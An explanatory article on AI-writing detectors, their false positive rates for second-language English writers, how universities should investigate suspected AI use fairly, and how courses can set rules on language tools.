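The usual measure is *perplexity*. To calculate it for two words, multiply their probabilities, take the square root and divide 1 by the result. For three words, take the cube root, and so on. Here are two ways to continue "Floods can cause", with invented probabilities:

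| Continuation | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| serious problems | 1/8 and 1/2 | 4 |
| untold misery | 1/128 and 1/8 | 32 |

A perplexity of 4 means the words were, on average, as predictable as a choice among four equally likely ones. A student who knows "serious problems" but not "untold misery" will write the more predictable phrase. L2 writers also learn stock phrases deliberately and may keep to sentence patterns they are sure of. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats L2 academic prose as a distinct variety of English whose recurring features make it predictable. A detector that measures only predictability cannot distinguish a learner's common words from a model's.

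A second group of detectors compares probabilities instead of using them directly. One of these, Binoculars, uses two language models. It measures how unlikely the text's words are under the first model, then divides this by how unlikely the second model's predictions at the same points are under the first. An unusual topic should raise both numbers, so the division partly corrects for it. The text looks machine-made if its words are barely more unlikely than the second model's predictions.

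The third method is to train a classifier. Developers collect many texts that they know were written by humans or by AI and adjust a program until it separates the two. GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector, work this way. A classifier can learn patterns that nobody specified, including coincidences in the training texts. If its human examples include little L2 writing, it may classify plain, repetitive English as AI-written even when a person wrote it.

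Training a detector does not necessarily solve the problem with predictable wording. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that trained detectors rely largely on how typical the wording is. But a trained detector can still separate plain human writing from AI text more accurately, and tests suggest that some commercial detectors do.

### Seven detectors and 91 essays

The best-known evidence of bias is from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 written for the TOEFL, a test of English for L2 speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least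 one.

The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues also checked 1,574 papers accepted for a machine learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. They found that abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the main language had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, even after allowing for review ratings.

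To test the explanation further, the researchers had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of the essays. When it gave the TOEFL essays richer wording, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so a flag was not simply a mistake. But it had rewritten the TOEFL essays too, and the detectors flagged those less often than before. These detectors evidently responded more to word choice than to whether a model had changed the text.

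The comparison has several weaknesses. The TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum, and the American essays were written by children answering different questions, so the groups differed in age and task as well as in language. The samples were small, as the researchers acknowledged. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The essays were also short, which gives a detector little text to analyze. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported after the study appeared that its own detector's error rates for L1 and L2 writers differed significantly only on texts below its 300-word minimum. The 61% figure describes seven early tools on one set of essays, so it is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of a detector on sale today.

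### Newer tests

A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. Measuring it requires texts that people certainly wrote. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) draws on six years of applications to an American master's programme in public policy, half of them from before applicants could have used ChatGPT much. Each application included at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words.

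On the older applications, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay by 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the essays were private, so neither company is likely to have trained its detector on them. The applicants were applying to a competitive graduate programme in English, so the result may not hold for students in a beginners' writing class.

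The low rates also depended on how the researchers used the software. They counted an essay as flagged only when GPTZero labeled it "AI written" with high confidence. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold. They also had to remove headers and essay questions from the files, which changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who pastes in the assignment question along with the essay could therefore get a flag that the student's own words would not have produced.

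In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If the false positive rate is below 1% for both groups, most of the difference must come from actual AI use. A higher rate of flags for L2 writers does not show that a detector is biased or that any particular L2 writer used AI.

Other studies give separate rates for each group. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three detectors on 72 journal abstracts published before ChatGPT. Pangram has published a comparison of its detector with Turnitin's on texts of at least 300 words. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four freely available detectors on essays by American school students, some of whom were still learning English. The table includes Desklib, which had the largest gap of the four between English learners and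 other students. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, which makes the writing software Grammarly.

| Test | Detector | L2 texts wrongly flagged | L1 texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven | 61% | 5% |
| Pratama | GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Pratama | ZeroGPT | 14% | 19% |
| Pratama | DetectGPT | 36% | 28% |
| Pangram | Pangram | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Pangram | Turnitin | 1.4% | 1.3% |
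| Basu and colleagues | Desklib | 23% | 15% |

Pratama had only 36 abstracts in each group, so the differences for ZeroGPT and DetectGPT amount to two or three abstracts. GPTZero's perfect result is also uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags 8% of human-written abstracts in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 36. Forty-four percent of the abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three detectors, so a teacher who suspects a student and keeps trying detectors until one flags the text will often get that result for honest work.

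Pangram's figures are impressive, but the company is making claims about its own product and a competitor's. It also reports no false positives on Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays, and says that GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1%, or one essay out of 91. Those essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to adjust their detectors to them, which makes the private application essays a better test.

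*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 research detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, a much larger sample than Liang and colleagues had. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English learners' essays as AI-generated, but learner status had a significant and sizeable effect on only four. The detector with the largest gap between learners and other students was no better than guessing at separating human from AI text, and the most accurate detector, Desklib, showed almost no gap.

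That reassuring result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Stowe and colleagues adjusted for the predictability and length of each essay, which hides part of the bias if detectors flag English learners because their wording is predictable. Second, Basu and colleagues found a gap of eight percentage points with Desklib on similar essays. They used its default cut-off, the score above which it labels a text as AI, while Stowe and colleagues chose one that balanced the two kinds of error on a sample of texts. The same software can therefore look fair or unfair depending partly on its settings.

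The choice of product matters even more. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open detectors, which anyone can download, wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. When they required a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%, only one commercial detector could find AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before AI text became common, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Those pages were not specifically by L2 writers, but the difference shows that one detector's error rate is a poor guide to another's.

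*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure. It mentions one study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments, but considers errors most common on the work of students who learned English later. The newer tests support the claim about later learners for some open detectors, but for the best commercial ones they have found little or no difference between L1 and L2 writers on texts of a few hundred words or more.

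### What a human editor does to the score

Editing by another person can also change a student's score. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 detectors on the original and edited versions of 135,389 second-language documents, mostly academic manuscripts and admission essays. It measured false positives on the documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contained no ChatGPT text.

The 13 detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four that used only word predictability flagged more than 99% of the unedited documents, while Binoculars flagged almost none. After editing, two trained classifiers, MAGE and RADAR, flagged fewer documents, but Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which compare probabilities, flagged more. Heavier editing generally went with larger shifts in the same direction, although the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven detectors.

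L2 writing often combines plain, predictable words with less predictable errors, such as a missing article or a wrong preposition. This complicates the idea that it looks machine-made because it is predictable. Correcting the grammar may make a text more predictable, while replacing plain words with rarer ones makes it less so. Editing could therefore make the same student's text more or less likely to be flagged, depending on what the editor changed and which detector the teacher used.

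The study cannot show whether detectors treat L2 writers worse than L1 writers, because it included no L1 writers. A detector that flags every L2 manuscript might also flag every L1 manuscript.

The detectors were also publicly available research tools, and the researchers did not adjust them for these documents. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them. A higher cut-off might have greatly reduced some of the rates near 100%. The study did not test Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, so its figures are weak evidence of those products' error rates.

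The study also did not measure how much AI text the detectors miss. A program that labelled everything as human would have a false positive rate of 0% but detect no AI text. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the company that edited and supplied the documents. Wordvice has an interest in showing that detectors can wrongly flag its customers' writing. But some of the results were unwelcome to the company, since several detectors were more likely to flag a document after Wordvice had edited it.

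### How many flagged writers are innocent

The probability that a flag is correct depends on the detector's false positive rate, the share of students who used AI, and the share of those students the detector catches. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that a flag is 99% certain to be correct.

Take 1,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 200 and students wrote 800. A detector that catches 80% of the AI-written essays correctly flags 160. The number of students it wrongly flags is its false positive rate multiplied by 800:

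| False positive rate | Students wrongly flagged | All essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 168 | 5% |
| 10% | 80 | 240 | 33% |
| 61% | 488 | 648 | 75% |

At a false-positive rate of 61%, the average in Liang and colleagues' experiment, three out of four accusations based on a flag would be false. At 1%, one in 20 would be false, but eight students who wrote their own essays would still be accused.

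The last column also depends on how many essays are AI-written. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 are. The detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 16 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 980. Now 38% of the flags are wrong, although the detector's error rates haven't changed. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a class where few students use AI, and the teacher usually doesn't know how many do.

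An average false positive rate can also hide unequal treatment. If 200 of the 800 honest writers are L2 students and all eight false positives are theirs, the overall rate is still 1%, but the rate is 4% for the L2 students and zero for everyone else. A university that buys a detector should therefore ask for its false positive rate on the kind of L2 writing its students do, at the settings its teachers will use.

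The risk of a false flag adds up over a degree. A student who writes 40 essays without AI, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of getting at least one. That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If a detector reacts to a student's plain style, it may flag that student repeatedly and never flag a classmate. A second flag on the same student's work adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same writing habits could have caused both.

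### Text that a student wrote and a model edited

The arithmetic treats each essay as the work of either a student or a model. But many L2 writers now write a draft and ask a model to improve the English, and there is no agreed correct label for the result. The student supplied the content and most of the wording, and the model supplied the rest. GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, and its "mixed" label covers documents with both human and AI-generated text, but the definitions don't specify how many changes turn a correction into a rewrite.

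The choice of label can turn a detector's success into a failure. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, which is good evidence that both rarely mistake unaided academic prose for AI text. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract, and the detectors flagged many of the new versions:

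| Detector | Improved abstracts flagged | If the abstract counts as AI text | If the abstract counts as the author's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 64% | It caught 64% and missed 36% | Its false positive rate is 64% |
| GPTZero | 38% | It caught 38% and missed 62% | Its false positive rate is 38% |

The flags are the same in both columns, so the choice between them depends on what the detector is supposed to find. Pangram did fairly well at finding wording that a model had changed, but it did badly as a way to find authors who did not do their own research, because all the research was the authors' own. Gemini was asked to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so the figures do not show what would happen after a strict grammar correction.

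Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a similar result for letters to a medical journal. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished the English. Du and Koga criticise that study for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers. Pratama also classified authors by their institution's country, so the "L1" and "L2" labels in that comparison are approximate.

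In Pratama's study, GPTZero did not flag any of the original abstracts. After ChatGPT or Gemini had improved them, it gave the L2 group an average AI score of 45%, compared with 31% for the L1 group. It labelled 25% of the improved L2 abstracts as entirely AI-generated, compared with 11% of the L1 ones. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly on the other two detectors.

GPTZero may have been biased against the L2 authors, or the models may have changed more of their wording because there was more to correct. Pratama's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the edit ratios for the two groups would help. Either way, L2 writers could attract more suspicion than L1 writers for using the same permitted help.

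A low score is not proof of honesty either, because some tools disguise AI text so that detectors miss it.

A correct detection may not show misconduct. If an L2 student has Claude correct an essay's English and a detector flags it, the detector may be right that a model chose some of the words. But a misconduct panel could not tell from the result whether the course allows language correction.

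## Investigating a suspected text fairly

Some US universities have stopped using AI detectors, a trend Chopra (2026) was still reporting in October 2026 in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 wrong flags. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector reached its results, and cited early evidence of bias against L2 writers.

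The evidence of bias is now weaker, at least for the best commercial detectors, but Vanderbilt's other reasons still hold. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that a major Australian university used AI technology to accuse about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, most often for using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong.

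Without a detector, suspicion usually starts with a teacher who thinks an essay sounds like ChatGPT.

### How well people recognise AI text

In early tests, human readers were poor at detecting AI-generated text. Casal and Kessler (2023) asked 72 reviewers for linguistics journals whether research abstracts were written by people or by ChatGPT. The reviewers were right only 38.9% of the time, worse than guessing. At the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to real psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers did not know about the test and missed 94% of the answers.

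People who often use language models can be much better at recognizing AI-generated text than people who rarely use them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people read 300 English articles, half of them AI-generated. Readers who rarely used language models did little better than guessing, but the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article.

This is good evidence that AI text can be recognisable, but a lecturer is usually a single reader whose accuracy nobody has measured. The human articles were also published work, so the result is weak evidence about an L2 student's essay, particularly one that a model has only corrected. A department that wants to rely on a marker's judgment could first test it on a mix of AI-generated essays and old essays from the same course, including some that L2 students wrote before ChatGPT.

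In *‘OMG! You used AI’*, Mohale, Sevnarayan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when markers rely on untested impressions. About 20 markers on a first-year writing course at a large South African distance university described what made them suspect AI. They listed words such as "robust", "foster", "nuanced" and "additionally", along with frequent headings, short paragraphs and colons in the middle of sentences. They were also suspicious of essays that seemed too good for the student's English. Most students on the course speak English as an additional language.

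Most of the markers said they began deducting marks once they suspected AI, although the university had no official policy on it. Some of the 309 students who answered a questionnaire said they now avoided certain words or structures. One, whose essay had received a poor mark for sounding like AI, had given up "good" writing for simple writing. Writing simply may not protect the student, since early detectors most often flagged plain, predictable English.

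Mohale and colleagues point out that writing courses used to encourage many of these words, especially for L2 students who wanted to sound academic. The researchers did not establish which essays involved AI, so they could not measure how often the markers were wrong. But the study shows that a student can lose marks on suspicion alone, without an accusation they could respond to.

### Whether universities report L2 students more often

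Çelik claims that universities report international students two to three times as often as domestic students, despite similar conduct. The evidence for the difference in reporting is much better than the evidence that conduct is similar.

The lower figure matches a 2015 study by Bertram Gallant, Binkin and Donohue. *International Students Reported for Academic Integrity Violations* (Fass-Holmes, 2017) summarises that study: over five academic years at a public university on the US West Coast, international students were more than twice as likely as domestic students to be reported for a violation. The higher figure may come from a report by the University of Windsor in Canada. Student Discipline Defense, a law firm's website, cites that report for the claim that international students *break* the rules three times as often, but a university can count only the violations it learns of.

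Other counts show larger gaps. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 14 American public universities found 5.1 reports of alleged cheating per 100 international students in 2014–15, compared with one per 100 domestic students (reported in Fortune, 2016). The newspaper had asked 50 universities for data, so the 14 that replied may not be typical. A 2016 study by The Times of more than 100 British universities found that students from outside the EU were four times as likely to be caught cheating as UK and EU students (cited by Study International).

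Unequal detection could produce such gaps by itself. Suppose a university has 1,000 international and 1,000 domestic students, and 100 in each group copy passages into their essays. If markers notice 30 of the international students who copied but only 10 of the domestic ones, international students get three times as many reports for the same conduct. Guy Curtis, in an overview for Australia's higher education regulator, explains that markers might notice more copying by international students because a fluent copied paragraph stands out in an essay with weaker English but blends into an L1 student's prose. A university official quoted by The Miami Student (2017) gave much the same explanation for the high number of international students reported at Miami University in Ohio.

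Studies that Curtis cites found no difference in plagiarism between international and local students in Australia. However, the two largest Australian studies of contract cheating, in which students pay someone else to do their work, both found more of it among international students. Having English as an additional language predicted contract cheating better than being an international student did, which suggests that the difficulty of studying in a second language was part of the reason.

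Copied prose that stands out cannot explain every report, since Fass-Holmes found that exam misconduct was the most common violation among reported international students at a West Coast university. Fass-Holmes also suggests that growing enrolment could explain the higher risk that Bertram Gallant and colleagues found, but growth would raise the number of reports without necessarily changing the rate per student.

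The claim of similar conduct is therefore plausible for plagiarism, but the Australian evidence contradicts it for contract cheating. Isley and colleagues' study of American application essays suggests that international applicants used AI more than domestic ones. None of these averages is evidence against a particular student. At the West Coast university, fewer than 7.5% of international students had a reported violation of any kind.

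### The expulsion of Haishan Yang

A case at the University of Minnesota shows how far a marker's suspicion can lead. According to the Minnesota Daily, Haishan Yang grew up in southern China speaking Southern Min and already had a doctorate in economics when he began a second one, in health economics. In August 2024 he took a written exam for that degree. The instructions, quoted in administrative judge McKenzie's *Order of Dismissal* (2025), barred "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools".

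The four graders suspected that Yang had used ChatGPT. They noticed an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading, and they put the exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with his. According to a summary by the law firm LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they found near-identical examples and phrasing, and judged his answers inconsistent with his earlier writing. Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response. He told the Minnesota Daily that he used ChatGPT to check his grammar as a non-native speaker, but decided against using it in this exam.

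TechSpot reports that a year before the exam, Yang submitted homework containing an instruction to make the text "more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. The leftover instruction is good evidence that he used a model on the homework, but much weaker evidence that he used one on the exam.

In November 2024 a panel voted 5–0 that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel accepted that the graders could identify AI-written work and cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony.

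Close matches with ChatGPT's answers are hard to dismiss, but students who have read the same standard material may also produce some of the same examples. Comparing the other candidates' answers with ChatGPT's would show how much overlap to expect from honest work. The graders' judgement that a text is AI-generated is weaker evidence unless somebody tests how well they recognise such text. Missing citations are also weaker evidence because they are common in hurried writing.

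During the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new answers with ChatGPT to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped this because the panel does not create new evidence. That rule is reasonable if the student has had a proper chance to run the same test beforehand. The Minnesota Court of Appeals noted that Yang had known about the AI evidence for months.

The university upheld the expulsion in January 2025. An administrative judge dismissed Yang's complaint about the handling of his data that May, and in October a federal court dismissed his due process lawsuit without prejudice, so he could file it again. On 2 February 2026 the Court of Appeals affirmed the expulsion, though some of his other lawsuits were still open. The court reviewed whether the university had followed its procedures and had substantial evidence, but did not decide for itself who had written the answers.

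### Naming the rule and checking the content

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, judges how the university reached its decision. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI places the burden of proof on the university, so students do not have to prove that they wrote the work themselves.

Suppose an economics teacher suspects the flood insurance essay that a student wrote in Chinese and had a model translate. "You used AI" is too vague an accusation if the course allows some AI use. The university should tell the student in writing which rule it thinks the student broke and which passages look suspicious and why, and share its evidence, including any detector report. This is especially important for L2 writers, who may not think of Grammarly or a translator as AI. The student might answer the vague accusation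 with "Yes, for my English", which the teacher could mistake for a confession to generating the whole essay.

The next step is to check the references and content, because this needs nothing from the student and may settle the matter. But a real reference can look invented. If the student translated a Chinese article's title into English, a search for the English title may find nothing. The teacher should ask for the original title or a copy of the article before drawing any conclusion.

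One of the cases in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* involved a postgraduate whose essay contained false references. The university treated them as a strong indication of AI use. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student without adequately explaining why it found this evidence unconvincing. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to reconsider the case, and the student accepted.

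Translation can also produce odd wording. Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take more risks, but the usual Chinese term literally means "moral risk". A student who writes "moral risk" may have used a translation program or a dictionary, or may have put a copied passage through a paraphrasing tool to disguise it. The phrase alone does not show which tool the student used, but it is a good reason to ask how the student wrote the paragraph.

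### Asking for drafts and comparing earlier writing

Notes and drafts can show how the essay developed. For this student, the Chinese draft is the most useful document, because it would show that the argument existed before the translation. The teacher needs someone who can read Chinese, and should look for dated versions of the draft, since a model can also generate one.

Version history, the record of changes that programs such as Google Docs keep, is easy to misread. If 1,000 English words appear in a single paste, the student may have copied them from a chatbot, but may also have written them in another program or pasted a translation of their own draft. A student who retypes a generated essay produces a history that looks like ordinary writing. The OIA advises universities to explain what they think such data shows and let the student respond. Missing drafts are weak evidence unless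 students on the course were told to keep them.

Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work may reveal a sudden change. The comparison is fairest when the tasks are similar, since an L2 writer with two weeks and a dictionary will usually write better English than the same person in a one-hour exam. A proofreader may also have corrected the earlier essay. The student needs to know which texts the university is comparing so that they can explain such differences.

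One university compared an autistic student's essay with earlier ones but did not share all of the evidence. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case. The case summary does not describe the student as an L2 writer, but an L2 writer with an unusual style could easily face the same problem.

Help from a tutor can explain a sudden improvement in a student's writing, but it may break another rule. In one case the OIA reviewed, Turnitin had attributed much of an international student's assignment to AI. The panel found that the student had used AI and also colluded with a tutor, whose help went beyond what the university's proofreading policy allowed. The panel required the student to retake the module and lowered their overall degree mark by 10%.

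The OIA considered the collusion finding reasonable but found that the university had not shown what evidence supported the finding on AI. The panel had treated the student as admitting to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but according to the transcript, the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university had not considered drafts, although its procedures required it to ask for them. It had also not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for L2 writers. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the allegations from the start.

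### Questioning the writer

In British universities, a meeting to question a student about their work is often called a *viva*. It can catch students who do not understand what they submitted, but it also tests spoken English. Many L2 students write much better than they speak, because writing gives them time to look up words and revise. A student may answer hesitantly because they find it hard to speak English, are nervous or did not write the essay.

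The teacher can reduce this problem by letting the student bring the essay, read the questions and take time to think. "Why might a farmer refuse a cheap loan?" is a better question than "What does 'collateral' mean?", because the student may have looked up that word once and forgotten it. If the student struggles to explain a point in English, a colleague who speaks Chinese could listen to the explanation in Chinese. Even a good answer does not prove that the student wrote the essay.

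The questions should also cover how the student worked. In another case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university called an international student to a viva after Turnitin flagged their coursework. It decided that the student had not shown that they understood the work well or had written it themselves. It gave the work a mark of zero and required the student to resubmit it. The student replied that too much time had passed for them to remember the work well. They had used Grammarly, and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language.

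The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had not shared its evidence before the viva, had asked only about the subject and not about how the student had worked, and had not seriously considered the point about Grammarly. It had also relied on the viva alone. The OIA recommended that the university offer to reconsider the case, which left open whether the student had broken a rule.

### Deciding, and matching the response to the cause

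In the cases above, the test was whether misconduct was more likely than not. The investigator should consider how independent the pieces of evidence are. A high detector score, a marker's impression and a list of typical AI words could all result from one writer's formal style, so they may not be three separate pieces of evidence. A false reference and a poor explanation of the argument add more because they do not depend on that style.

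A proper inquiry can still find against the student. In one OIA case, a student admitted in a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, which they had not declared on the submission form. The university also considered the student's draft notes and their written and spoken responses. It gave a mark of zero, and the OIA found both the process and the penalty fair. The student had already learned about the rules through an earlier misconduct case, so ignorance of them was not a convincing explanation.

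The response should depend on why the student broke the rule, as it should with copying. If the economics student thought translation was allowed, the teacher could explain the rule and ask for a new version. Someone who knew the rule and submitted a generated essay as their own has a much weaker case for leniency. The OIA considers it good practice to teach rather than punish after a minor or first offence, and expects universities to explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough.

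The "more likely than not" standard also allows many errors. If a panel finds against 100 students and is only 60% sure each time, about 40 of them are probably innocent. That may be tolerable when the result is a conversation and a second attempt, but it is hard to defend when the result is expulsion. Expulsion can be even worse for an international student. LCW notes that Yang's expulsion also ended his student status and his legal right to remain in the United States.

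## Setting AI rules for courses that teach or test English

One student who complained to the OIA had used Grammarly, believing this was acceptable because English was not their first language. A clear rule about language tools in the assignment instructions might have prevented the dispute. To write one, a teacher has to decide what the course assesses, which kinds of help would do the assessed work for the student, and how students will show what they did. The teacher can then check how the rule would apply to an imaginary L2 student and decide the consequence of a first breach.

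### What each course assesses

In an English writing class for L2 undergraduates, one student's essay on city transport contains the sentence "A bus carry more people than a car". In a master's engineering module with students from several countries, one report on a footbridge design contains "The beam bend 18 mm under full load". Claude corrects the verbs to "carries" and "bends".

If an essay's grammar has been corrected, an English teacher can't use it to judge whether the student can make a verb agree with its subject. An engineering lecturer wants to know whether a figure such as 18 mm is right and what the student would do about it, and correcting the verb affects neither. If university policy leaves the choice to them, the teacher can therefore bar grammar correction and the lecturer can let students use it freely.

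The lecturer's mark scheme has to match the AI rule. If it gives 10% of the marks for good English, a student can use a model to earn them. The lecturer could instead award those marks for an engineering quality, such as whether a colleague could check the design from the report. English teachers have a similar problem. *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* warns that marking for clarity and coherence can reward AI output over student learning.

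Students may ask why they should learn verb endings if they will always have Claude. One reason is that people who have learned to do something themselves understand what goes into it and can use the software better. A student who doesn't know the difference between "unwilling to borrow" and "unable to borrow" cannot notice when a model uses the wrong one. This is a better reason than the one Pecorari recalls maths teachers giving for learning arithmetic. They said that nobody would always have a calculator, which turned out to be wrong.

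### Whether students write better without the tool

English teachers also need to know whether using AI would help students learn, and essays written with AI are poor evidence of this. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared compositions by 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong. About half had used early models, and the rest had used ChatGPT or its competitors. Weaker writers scored higher with the newer models, which may have hidden how much trouble those students had with English. The two groups wrote different kinds of text, so the models may not explain the whole difference in scores.

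A better test is what students can do after they stop using the tool. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), 117 students wrote and revised an essay with ChatGPT, a human coach, a set of checklists or no extra help. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that they were Chinese students working in English. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most but gained no more knowledge than the others and were no better at applying it elsewhere. This is good evidence that a better essay does not prove learning, but it is weaker evidence about learning English because the tests measured knowledge of the topic.

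In *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy*, Aldamen, Alawneh and colleagues (2026) studied 120 Jordanian undergraduates in six English as a foreign language (EFL) classes. Two classes had ordinary lessons without ChatGPT. Two could ask ChatGPT for ideas, explanations and better wording, but not for whole paragraphs. The last two used a version instructed to ask questions, such as what evidence supported a claim, and to leave the writing to the student. All the students also wrote supervised essays without AI, which two raters scored out of 20 without knowing which group each student was in.

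| Group | Before | Just after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 9.8 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT that asked questions | 10.4 | 13.8 | 13.6 |

After adjustment for initial differences, the question-asking group had gained 0.9 points more at four weeks than the ordinary ChatGPT group and 1.7 points more than the group without ChatGPT. The ordinary ChatGPT group also gained slightly more than the students who had no AI, so these results don't support a complete ban on AI in lessons.

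The difference may be partly explained by how students used ChatGPT's wording. In 52.5% of the cases where the researchers could trace something in a draft to ordinary ChatGPT, students had copied it with little change. The figure for the question-asking group was 2.5%. One student who used ordinary ChatGPT said that sometimes "the idea was coming from the tool more than from me".

The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so an unusually strong class could account for part of the result. The test essays were about AI, harm and consciousness, topics that students had practised discussing with the question-asking version. Three of the four scoring criteria were about the argument and one was about the language. The study is therefore stronger evidence that students learned to argue than that their grammar improved.

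Grammar may be the hardest thing to learn from software feedback. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) combines 33 studies of such feedback, from grammar checkers to ChatGPT. Just after the feedback, students' grammar and spelling were 0.31 standard deviations better, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile, but this advantage had disappeared in later tests. The gains in structure, content and coherence lasted, and L2 learners seemed to benefit most overall. However, the improvements transferred little to new writing tasks, and the effect of ChatGPT's feedback on its own was not statistically significant.

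The best kind of feedback may depend on a student's level. In *Sustainable L2 writing pedagogy in Turkish higher education*, intermediate learners improved more with generative AI feedback than with automated feedback on form. Advanced learners did better than intermediate learners with the feedback on form. A rule that suits one class may therefore need changing for a more advanced class.

Yuan (2026), in *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, compared two ways of prompting students to think. The 92 Chinese students who completed the study all used the same AI model for four practice essays. One group received prompts about their own drafts and the other received standard prompts. Average scores on essays written without AI rose from 70.5 to 73.9 in the first group and from 69.6 to 71.5 in the second, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant.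 No group practised without AI, so practice alone could explain the rise.

An English teacher could reasonably conclude from these studies that students should use a model to get questions about their writing and find problems in it, but should write the sentences themselves. Nobody has shown that having a model correct every mistake teaches L2 writers to stop making them.

### What to allow in each course

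The teacher and the lecturer can now apply the test of whether the model does the assessed work to each kind of help.

| Help from a model | English writing class | Engineering module |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Barred | Free |
| Pointing out errors without correcting them | Allowed after the first draft | Free |
| Asking questions about the argument | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suggesting ideas | Allowed as short notes, with a declaration | Allowed for background, but not for choosing the design |
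| Translating the student's own draft | Barred | Allowed with a declaration |
| Writing paragraphs from notes | Barred | Barred where the report justifies the design |
| Doing the calculations | Not relevant | Barred |

In the engineering module, students must declare any AI translation because a model might change "may crack" to "will crack". The English class allows AI to suggest ideas only as short notes, so that students still have to write the sentences.

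The teacher could change the rule during the term. Once students can correct their own verbs fairly reliably, the class could move on to judging Claude's corrections.

### How students can show what they did

#### A ban with supervised writing

A ban on AI is hard to enforce when students write at home. Even Yuan's "no AI" tests relied on trust, because students took them in their own time without supervision. Aldamen and colleagues had students write their test essays under supervision with the internet turned off, which gives much better evidence of what each student can do alone.

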